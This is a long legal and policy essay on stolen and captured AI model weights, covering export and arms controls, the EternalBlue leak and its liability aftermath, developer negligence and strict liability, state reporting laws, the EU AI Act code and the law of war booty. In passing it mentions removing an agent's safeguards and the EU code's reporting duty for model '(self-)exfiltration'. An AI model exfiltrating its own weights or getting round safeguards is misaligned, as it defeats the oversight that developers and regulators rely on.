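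*AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that a model which explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the explanation combines public sources, and that there is a high chance of liability. That seems too confident, because the Atomic Energy Act's main criminal provisions on disclosure require intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or at least reason to believe the disclosure would do so. A developer that trained its model to refuse such questions could deny both. The Act also covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a model that is dangerous because it can hack.

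Congress could pass a similar law for weights. It might restrict every model above a certain capability as soon as its training ends, without requiring proof that the owner kept it secret or that it had never leaked. Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but also call such classification a classic prior restraint. Restrictions on weights would be easier to defend in court than restrictions on research papers if judges agree that weights are not speech. The law would still bind foreigners no better than the Act does.

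### Arguments over listing frontier weights

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI became a weapon when it began to carry out tasks instead of only giving advice. He imagines a teenager who removes an AI agent's safeguards and tells it to design a lethal virus and have a laboratory make it. He notes that Americans may not own a tank with a working gun, yet anyone can use an agent that could soon do more damage.

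The argument from cyberattacks is less speculative. According to Mayer Brown, the disputed bypass behind the June order to Anthropic allegedly gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. A hostile operator could retrain the model instead of using a bypass. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that a laboratory's decision on whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

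Opponents reply that a weapon is something people make to cause harm, whereas frontier models mostly write code, answer questions and do office work. Smith concedes that this argument has force. A driver can kill a crowd with a car, but governments let people own cars because the economy depends on them. The encryption controls failed largely because banks and shops came to need strong encryption, and the munitions list then hurt American sellers more than foreign armies. Just Security warns that blanket restrictions on what models may answer would cripple the models, while Chinese developers would carry on without comparable limits.

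Others doubt that a ban would work, since criminals and hostile states would ignore it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares this objection to the claim that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. It answers that gun bans have improved public safety in many countries, and that most people who want a banned model would need a download site or a cloud company, which the government can regulate. This is a good answer for amateurs, but a much weaker one for a military institute with its own chips and a stolen copy of the model.

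Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes restrictions on open weights and argues that part of the American case against Chinese models is really about trade. Trade law already has remedies for dumping, in which a state-backed company sells below cost to damage its rivals. This is a fair warning against using arms law to protect an industry, though it does not address the worry about viruses and hacking.

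Researchers would probably bear much of the burden. NTIA says restricting weights could slow work on safety, security and bias, and warns that investment and talent might move to other countries. Under the ITAR, a foreign researcher in the United States would need permission to handle listed weights, and the State Department considers every citizenship the person has ever held. In 2009 a judge sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired professor in Tennessee, to four years in prison, partly because he had let two graduate students, from China and Iran, work with technical data from a military drone project.

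No government seems to have classed general-purpose frontier weights as a munition. The United States used civilian export law for its 2025 rule on weights and its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China is considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models, but restricting their export is also different from classing them as weapons.

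The ITAR already cover software directly related to listed military equipment, so a model trained to guide a particular missile needs no new entry. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* describes whether the model itself is a "defense article" as a recurring question for companies. In 2019 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which agree on common export control lists, added software specially designed or modified for military cyberattacks to their munitions list, and Britain and the European Union have adopted the entry. A general model would not meet that description, but the institute's version might if it had retrained the model for hacking. A cloud company in a country that has adopted the entry could then need an arms licence to send the file abroad.

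The main advantage of putting stolen weights on the munitions list is that a thief could not escape export controls by posting the file. The Commerce Department could achieve much the same by adding stolen weights to the exception it already makes for printable guns, and the developer would then not have to treat every foreign customer and employee as a possible arms buyer.

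## Who answers for harm done with a stolen tool: EternalBlue and the duties of AI developers

Arms and export rules let a government punish people for passing on a dangerous file, but they provide no compensation for people harmed by an attacker who uses it. No court seems to have decided who must pay for harm done with a stolen AI model. The closest precedent is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that researchers and former officials attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA). After it leaked in 2017, attackers used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

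### From the leak to WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. It let an attacker run code on another machine without a password or anyone there clicking on a link. This made it well suited to a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and tried to auction it, but found no buyer, according to Wikipedia. International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked* reports that the NSA warned Microsoft about the leak but did not tell the public. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. Many organisations had not installed the patch. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers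 before the first big attack.

That attack, WannaCry, began on 12 May. It encrypted the files on more than 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries and demanded payment in bitcoin. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and the British government later put the cost to its health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss go up to about $4 billion. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sharply criticised the US government. Smith compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles.

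NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies in Ukraine use. It then spread through those companies' networks using EternalBlue and other tools. The attackers demanded a ransom, but most victims could not recover their files. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, and a White House official later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

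The United States and several allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and Russia for NotPetya two months later. Both countries denied it, and neither has paid anything. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and other attacks. An indictment made public in 2021 added two more men, though Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* counts only two defendants in total. The article lists no convictions. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, but none has stood trial.

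Nobody has faced public charges for the leak itself. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, received a nine-year sentence in 2019 for keeping a huge collection of secret files at home, but prosecutors did not accuse him of supplying the Shadow Brokers.

### Merck's insurance claim

NotPetya reached the American drug company Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim* reports that Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion.

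Merck had "all risks" property insurance worth up to $1.75 billion, and the policies expressly covered corrupted data. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or their agents. The insurers' consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Many insurers settled, but eight were still disputing about $700 million on appeal.

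Those eight insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will. In May 2023 the appeals judges disagreed, holding that the exclusion required military action. The exclusion did not cover an attack on an accounting software company and its civilian customers, whoever was behind it, so the judges did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

They also looked at older cases. Courts had applied war exclusions to a passenger on the *Lusitania*, which a German submarine sank in 1915, and to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down when a military flare drifted onto it. A federal appeals court had refused to apply one to a Pan Am airliner that hijackers blew up.

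Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before New Jersey's highest court could hear the case. S&P Global describes a similar dispute between the food company Mondelez and the insurer Zurich, which they settled in 2022. The terms are secret, but both companies probably recovered a good part of their losses from insurers.

A victim of an attack with stolen weights might recover less, because insurers have since changed their policy wording. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Under such a clause, a hospital group could probably still claim for an attack on its own systems, but not for one that shut down hospitals nationwide. To refuse a claim, the insurer would also need evidence that a state was behind the attack, which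 is harder to find when a state institute also rents its model to criminals.

### Why the NSA did not have to pay

People can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets them sue over negligence by federal employees, but its exceptions would block most claims over EternalBlue.

One exception bars claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that it applies to any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless act took place in the United States. British hospitals therefore had no claim under the Act.

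The discretionary function exception covers decisions that involve judgement about public policy, even bad ones. The NSA's decision to keep the Windows flaw secret for years so that it could use the flaw for spying is a clear example.

The discretionary function exception might not cover the loss of the tool if an employee broke a specific rule on storing classified files, because that employee had no discretion to exercise. But a claimant would have to prove how the tool got out, and the government can withhold evidence that would reveal state secrets. The claimant would also have to show that NotPetya infected its computers through EternalBlue rather than by another method, and explain why it had not installed the March patch.

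Congress can make agencies liable for poor security, but no law does this for stolen hacking tools as the Privacy Act does for personal data. That Act allows claims for certain wilful failures to protect the data. After hackers took the records of more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office, the D.C. Circuit let victims sue under the Act in 2019, and the government settled for $63 million.

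A private AI developer has no such immunity, so the NSA's position is a poor guide to what would happen to a developer whose weights were stolen.

### The institute and its state

Suppose the military institute in the running example tells the stolen model to attack an American hospital group. The model finds a flaw in the group's software, writes code to exploit it and shuts the systems down. A patient dies because an ambulance has to go to a more distant hospital.

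The officers responsible have committed crimes under US law, and it makes no difference that they used a stolen AI model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly transmit code and intentionally cause damage with it. The maximum sentence is usually ten years, but it is life if they recklessly cause a death.

Intent could be harder to prove if the model worked with little supervision. The officers might say they only wanted it to copy records and that it shut the systems down without being told to. A lesser offence covers people who break in deliberately and cause damage recklessly. Officers who removed a model's safeguards and then ran it in a hospital network would find it hard to deny recklessness.

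International law can also hold the state itself responsible. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. An institute of the armed forces is such an organ.

The position changes if the attacker is a criminal gang that rents the model from the institute. A state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the contra rebels, although it had armed, trained and financed them, because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. Renting a model to a gang involves much less control than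 the United States had over the contras. But the court also found that arming the contras was itself unlawful, and supplying a model for attacks on another country might be too.

A state that breaks international law owes full reparation, but the victim's government would have to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. Even a judgment may not produce prompt payment. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for damage that mines in the Corfu Channel had done to two warships, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. The hospital group could hardly sue the state in an American court, because state immunity normally bars suits over hacking from abroad.

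### What the cloud company knew

A cloud company that knows the model is stolen may be liable to the developer under trade secret law. It can be liable to the hospital group for helping with the attack only if it did more than host the model.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The companies knew the group used their services, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because they had not consciously taken part in the attack. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers could make the same argument.

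The hospital group would prefer *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). A woman kept the accounts for her partner's burglary business for five years, and the D.C. Circuit held her liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. She had knowingly helped a criminal enterprise in which violence was foreseeable, though she had not known of the killing. The cloud company would be in a similar position if it took a share of the rental income and knew that the institute had retrained the model for hacking.

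A letter telling the company that its copy is stolen therefore helps the developer more than it helps later victims. If the letter also describes attacks that customers have carried out with the model, the company will find it harder to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable.

### Suing the developer for negligence

The developer is the easiest defendant to bring before an American court and probably the most able to pay. The hospital group or the patient's family would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm.

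People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from criminals, but courts make exceptions for those who create the danger. Courts have long disagreed about whether drivers who leave their keys in the car are liable when a thief crashes it. In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), Montana's Supreme Court held that a gun owner had a duty to store the gun safely. But the owner was not liable when boys stole it from an unlocked truck and one of them shot another, because their acts broke the chain of causation.

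*Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983) is better for the patient's family. Two teenagers stole chemicals from an unsecured school laboratory and left them in some bushes, where an eight-year-old found them and suffered burns. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against the city. It reasoned that a theft does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that theft. That reasoning seems to fit model weights well, since developers warn that states want to steal them.

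The developer would rely on *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which a federal appeals court rejected claims against fertiliser companies over the Oklahoma City bombing. The judges held that the bombers' crime, not the sale of fertiliser, was the legal cause of the deaths. But an AI developer has usually tested its model's hacking skills before release, so it knows much more about them than a fertiliser seller knows about bombs.

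Juries can blame a defendant that ignored warnings more than the criminals who did the harm. In 2005 a New York jury found the Port Authority, a public agency, 68% responsible for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and the bombers 32%. The state's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011 because the agency was immune from liability for its security decisions, a defence that a private developer would not have.

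Proving that the theft made a difference may be the hardest part of the case. The hospital group must show that the institute used this particular model, but the records are on the institute's own servers. It must also show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. States have skilled hackers and other tools, and as open-weight models improve, the developer can more easily argue that the institute could have done the same job with one of those.

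In most states, negligence law lets strangers recover for injury and damaged property but not for purely financial loss. The patient's family therefore has a much better claim than a company that only lost sales while its suppliers were offline.

### How much security is reasonable

A well-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

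B < P × L

If a precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, *P* is the size of the reduction. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million a year on better security, and a theft would cause $10 billion of harm on average. If the spending cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%, it would prevent 2% × $10 billion, or $200 million, of expected harm, and the developer would be negligent not to spend the money. If the thief were a state so capable that the chance fell only from 50% to 49.5%, the benefit would be $50 million, and the developer could reasonably refuse. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence.

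### The case for and against strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site in Alaska and blew it up to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The state's supreme court held those responsible for the site strictly liable, even though the thieves had set off the explosion.

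That decision is the best precedent for strict liability over stolen weights, but the explosives went off where they were stored. The court did not have to decide whether strict liability would also cover dynamite that thieves carried off and used elsewhere months later. English law offers even less support, because the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which makes people strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from their land, does not normally cover the unforeseeable act of a stranger.

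The main argument for strict liability is that the developer profits from the model while strangers bear part of the risk. Judges and juries may also be poor at assessing a developer's security, much of which is secret. A developer that guards its weights reasonably well pays nothing under negligence law, however dangerous the model is, whereas strict liability would give it a reason to consider whether to train such a model at all. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made a general case in 2024 for treating training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

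One argument against strict liability is that courts usually reserve it for uncommon activities, and hundreds of millions of people use AI models for ordinary work. The damages could also exceed the developer's assets, and then the threat of more liability would have no effect. It would also be strange if a developer paid for every attack made with its stolen weights while one that published equally capable weights paid for none.

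A compromise would be to require insurance and cap liability, as Congress did for nuclear power plants in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. But that scheme excludes acts of war, so a similar one for AI might not cover an attack by a hostile army's institute.

Strict liability for defective products is unlikely to help victims either. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but a manufacturer has a defence if it did not put the product on the market. A developer could argue that it never put the stolen copy on the market.

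### What the developer must do under statute

Three recent laws mention the theft of model weights or cover it indirectly. All of them regulate the developer, not the thief.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Security | Publish a policy and follow it | Publish a detailed policy and follow it | "Adequate" protection |
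| Reporting a theft | If it results in death or injury, within 15 days | If it results in death or injury, within 72 hours | Within five days, under the voluntary code |
| Payment to victims | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which sets no minimum level of security. A developer could apparently comply by publishing a weak policy and following it.

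The developer must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the incident already qualifies as a critical safety incident. In the running example, the developer therefore has nothing to report under this part of the law when the thief sends the weights to the institute. It must report once the hospital patient dies, if it learns that the death is connected to the theft.

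The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that causes more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer's "storage" of a model can contribute to such a risk, so the law could cover an attack with stolen weights that causes this much damage, even if nobody is hurt.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The money does not go to victims, but the law leaves their existing rights intact. A hospital group suing for negligence could cite the developer's published framework as evidence of what the developer considered proper security.

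New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows SB 53 closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's original bill would have treated theft of weights as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires death or bodily injury, as SB 53 does in California.

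The New York deadline is shorter, however, at 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Penalties are also higher, with a maximum of $3 million for each violation after the first. The Act creates no right for victims to sue, and it lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's approval memo on models that an unaffiliated third party has modified. A developer reporting an incident that involves such a model may describe the limits of what it knows. This would help a developer whose stolen model the institute has retrained. A new state office can also add reporting requirements, and could perhaps require reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

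### The European duties

The EU rules are stricter on paper. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's *Recital 115* lists model theft among the threats providers should consider and suggests securing the weights. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

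The Act does not define "adequate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, count Article 55 among the provisions with legal shortcomings. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers may sign to show that they comply, gives more detail. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, outside attackers who do not work for states, and "other expected threat actors". The code does not list state attackers, but a frontier developer could hardly claim that it did not expect them. Signatories need not protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

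The code is also the only one of these texts that clearly makes the loss of weights reportable in itself. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning of their model's involvement. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It is unclear when the theft of a model would count as resolved, since the developer may never know whether any copies remain.

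A developer that has not signed the code could still dispute the duty by arguing that a theft with no known victims is not yet a serious incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and under the code, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict.

### Whether liability can improve security against states

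Critics of developer liability argue that no private company can stop a determined state. The EternalBlue leak supports this argument, since even the NSA could not keep its tools secret. In a 2024 report that the EU code cites as guidance, the research institute RAND judged that developers could not yet protect weights against the most capable states and would need government help.

Some developers have said that they do not aim that high. In November 2025, Anthropic was running its latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a standard called ASL-3, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). At the time, that standard covered attacks by criminals and most insiders, but not by states that made a special effort to target the company.

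But most thieves are not the best hackers of a major power. Linwei Ding got around Google's controls with a notes application, and the thief in the running example may be an ordinary employee. Even a state may use a simple method if one is available. A developer can stop many of these thefts but has too little reason to spend money on prevention if strangers bear the losses. Negligence law also does not require it to stop every attack, because under Hand's test it pays only if it left out a precaution that was worth its cost.

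The critics' argument is much stronger against strict liability. If a state would have stolen the weights whatever the developer did, making the developer pay does not improve its security, although it may discourage it from building the model. Strict liability would also make a private company the insurer for harm done by a foreign army, a risk that commercial insurers have been trying to exclude from their policies.

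There is little direct evidence on how much liability improves security. A 2011 study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found that US laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. This effect is small, and it comes from disclosure requirements rather than liability for damages.

When weights are stolen, disclosure may still be more useful than damages. The NSA's warning let Microsoft protect everyone who installed the March patch. An AI developer that discovers a theft could use its own copy of the model to look for the software flaws the thief is likely to find, and warn the companies that can fix them. This works only if the developer acts before the first attack, but neither state law requires it to report the theft by then.

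Liability can also discourage disclosure, because a developer that reports a theft gives future plaintiffs evidence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* partly addresses this by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant can still use the facts in the report. Legislators could require prompt reports of every theft of frontier weights and bar the use of those reports as evidence in civil cases, while leaving claimants free to prove negligence in other ways. Victims of a theft that no reasonable precaution would have stopped would still need another source of compensation, perhaps government-backed insurance like the scheme Congress created for terrorism losses in 2002.

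## Capture and espionage between states: military AI as war booty

Taking a developer's weights in peacetime is usually theft, but in an armed conflict a soldier may lawfully seize an enemy tank, which then becomes the property of the soldier's state. Armed forces now run AI models on drones and field servers, which enemy troops can capture like any other equipment. Whether the captor may then use the weights depends largely on rules written for physical property such as rifles, wagons and cash.

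### What an army may take

The main rules are in the Hague Regulations of 1907, part of a treaty on land warfare. Article 23(g) forbids an army to seize or destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Article 46 bars an occupying army from confiscating private property. Article 53 lets an occupying army take the enemy state's cash, arms, transport and, in general, any movable state property "which may be used for military operations".

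These articles are far from a complete code. *Captured Enemy Property* (1950, published online in 2017) quotes the lawyer H. A. Smith's remark that the "law of booty is almost unwritten". Lawyers fill the gaps with custom and analogy. In *War Booty in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the Geneva international law professor Robert Kolb explains that Article 53 now applies by analogy to the battlefield. Enemy state equipment captured there is war booty. It belongs to the captor's state from the moment of capture, without any court decision, and that state can do what it likes with it.

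Kolb says that legal opinion overwhelmingly favours the survival of the old right to booty, but a minority of scholars think it no longer exists. They think a state may take enemy equipment to help it fight the war, but not to enrich itself. An army may use a captured model to plan operations under both views, but renting it to paying customers, as the institute in the running example does, looks more like enrichment.

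Russian troops in Ukraine have used an American-made Bradley fighting vehicle that they captured from Ukrainian forces. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), Ronald Alcala, an American military lawyer, treats such captured vehicles as the lawful property of the capturing state.

Booty belongs to the state, so a soldier who takes equipment for personal gain commits pillage, which is a war crime. The line is harder to draw when a private body wants the technology. In 2022 the Russian defence think tank CAST offered a reward for a THeMIS, a small unmanned ground vehicle made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, so that Russia could learn from it. A Ukrainian charity was using one to evacuate casualties. Christopher Malis and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, write in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) that no rule forbids a bounty on property, but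 they doubt that military necessity justifies seizing property in order to copy it.

Their second post for the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) concludes that soldiers who took the vehicle for the reward would probably commit pillage. It also points out that Russia could exploit a loophole by claiming the vehicle as booty for direct military use and then handing it to the think tank to copy.

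### The drone that Iran copied

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone, and showed it on television almost intact. American officials said its operators had lost control of it, while Iran said its specialists had taken control electronically. President Obama asked for the drone back, and Iran refused. Iran unveiled a copy of the drone in 2014. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and said it was based on the RQ-170.

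The American drone that Iran captured in 2011 was not war booty, because the two countries were not at war. Iran complained that the drone had entered its airspace without permission, and no international court ruled on whether Iran could keep it. The American copy of Germany's V-1 flying bomb is a clearer wartime example. American engineers received V-1 wreckage from Britain in July 1944, and the United States was testing its own version by October.

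Captured hardware takes work to copy. Iran needed more than two years to present its copy of the captured RQ-170 drone, and outside analysts doubted that it matched the original. An army that captures model weights needs only the software and chips to run them.

### White's argument about learning

Samuel White, a researcher in military law at UNSW Canberra, applies the law of capture to AI in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026). An army may repair a captured tank and send it back into battle, or dismantle a captured radar to learn how it works. Scholars agree that the law permits this but disagree about why. If an army lawfully captures an autonomous drone, White sees little reason to treat its software differently from its hardware. Both are military property, so the captor may extract the model, study it and reverse engineer it.

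White sees the difficulty in what a captor can do with a model after capturing it. The law of booty rests on the assumption that a fixed object changes hands, such as a tank, which remains recognisably the same tank after repairs. But a captor can retrain a model on new data, adapt it to other environments or build it into weapons unrelated to the original drone, and the model may then be worth far more than on the day of its capture. White describes the weights as a mathematical record of thousands or even millions of operational decisions, and compares capturing them to acquiring "institutional experience". The captor therefore gains knowledge that it can keep developing.

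Many military systems now rely on models hosted elsewhere, so a captured drone may contain only a fraction of what made it effective, while a captured server could contain several usable models. White does not think states necessarily need new rules for such captures, because existing law is broad enough to permit most of them. But he wants lawyers to treat capture as a transfer of military knowledge as well as equipment.

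White's reading of the existing law is convincing, but the contrast with older equipment is partly a matter of degree. Iran also learned from the RQ-170 and used that knowledge in new drones. The weights on a captured drone normally stay the same until somebody trains them further, which takes data, chips and skill. The ease of copying may be the bigger change, because an army that captures one model can run as many copies as its chips allow, which it can't do with a captured tank. The original army also keeps its own copy, so both sides can lawfully use the same model against each other.

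### Weights on a drone, on a server and over a network

Suppose enemy troops recover a US Army drone that stores the weights of a model the Army trained itself. The drone is state property with a military use, so it is booty, and the Hague Regulations do not prohibit the captor from reading its memory. The captor's state may copy the weights to its own drones or pass them to a manufacturer. If the Army sued over its trade secrets, the captor would argue that it had not used improper means because the law of war permitted the taking.

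The result is less certain in the wartime variant of the running example, where enemy troops capture a server on which US forces run a private developer's model under licence. The server is booty, but the weights, if they are property, still belong to the developer. Malis and Nasu show that military manuals differ on whether private property can be taken as booty. The US manual allows this if the property is "susceptible to direct military use", which it explains as necessary and indispensable for the conduct of war. Under Denmark's manual, the test is whether the side that lost the item used it in military operations, regardless of who owns it. A model used to help plan operations would probably meet the Danish test and might meet the American one. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Norway limit booty to public property, so an American developer might be better protected under Canada's manual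 than under its own government's.

Even if the weights are not booty, an occupying army may be able to use them until the war ends. Article 53 also allows it to seize private "munitions of war", but it must return them and pay compensation when peace comes. In 1956, a Singapore court applied this rule to oil that Japan had taken from private oilfields in the Dutch East Indies (the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the case in its casebook entry on booty). The court held that oil still in the ground was not munitions of war, partly because an army could not use it without extracting and refining it. The companies therefore still owned the oil.

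Weights are ready to use, so they resemble munitions more than crude oil does. But calling a general model a munition would be a stretch if it is used mostly to write reports. Returning a copied file would achieve little, so in practice the developer would ask for money.

To get it, the developer would first have to show that its weights are property. Malis and Nasu think that the protection of private property reasonably extends to the technology inside a machine. They rely on the trial of managers of the German chemical company IG Farben after the Second World War, in which the judges applied the protection to company shares as well as physical goods. That helps the developer only so much, because shares are an established kind of property and weights are not. (When states seized enemy patents, they took over the legal rights themselves under domestic legislation.)

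If enemy hackers copy the weights during the war but take no hardware, there is no booty because no object changes hands. But Article 24 of the Hague Regulations permits the measures necessary for obtaining information about the enemy. In *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) note that the US manual lists learning about technological developments among the cyber operations that might not amount to attacks. They add that armies may lawfully direct intelligence gathering at civilians, so the hackers could presumably copy the weights lawfully from the developer's servers.

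*Cyber Pillage* (Greulich and Jensen 2020) argues that copying data can be pillage, but only if it is connected to an armed conflict and done for private or personal use. A military hacker who sold the weights for personal profit could meet that test, while an institute that used them to fight the war would not. Even the hacker may not have committed pillage, because the International Criminal Court requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, and copying leaves the owner's file in place, as it did when Aleynikov copied files from Goldman Sachs.

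The law of war may therefore protect a developer better against soldiers who carry off a server holding its model weights than against hackers who copy the same weights over the internet.

### Whether data is an object

Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object" in the law of war. The answer affects which copies of a model's weights an enemy may delete, but it does not settle who owns captured weights. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, armies may attack only military objectives and must spare civilian objects. If data is not an object, deleting it may fall outside those rules.

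In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, most of the experts thought that data is not an object because it is intangible, while a minority would count some data as an object. Governments are divided too. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 36 states that had published their views on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, 32 of which had covered the law of war.

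Some governments treat a cyber operation as an attack only if it causes physical harm, and they generally do not count data as an object. Others also count operations that stop a system from working as attacks, and they protect essential civilian data. According to Bobenrieth and Watts, Israel requires physical damage, while France considers an operation an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily.

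In December 2023, Ukraine's military intelligence announced that it had destroyed Russia's entire tax database. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* uses the case to illustrate the dispute over whether civilian data is an object under the law of war. If it is, the operation violated that law. On the opposite view, the law did not apply to the operation because it damaged nothing physical.

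AI models do not fit neatly into either view. In the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska reports from an expert workshop that some experts class models as "process data" and their training material as "content data". This distinction could favour protecting weights, because a system stops working without them but may keep running after someone deletes an archive.

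Whether weights are an object makes little difference to the military institute's copy. If they are, the copy is a military objective when the institute uses it to fight, and if they are not, the rule protecting civilian objects does not cover it. The question matters more for the developer's original. It is a civilian object as long as it makes no effective contribution to military action, but on the narrow view that weights are not an object, an enemy could delete it without carrying out an attack. The developer's best argument would then be that Article 23(g) restricts the destruction of enemy property even outside attacks, though this works only if weights count as property.

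### Legal review of a captured model

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. White asks whether a captured model becomes a new weapon once the captor has substantially retrained it.

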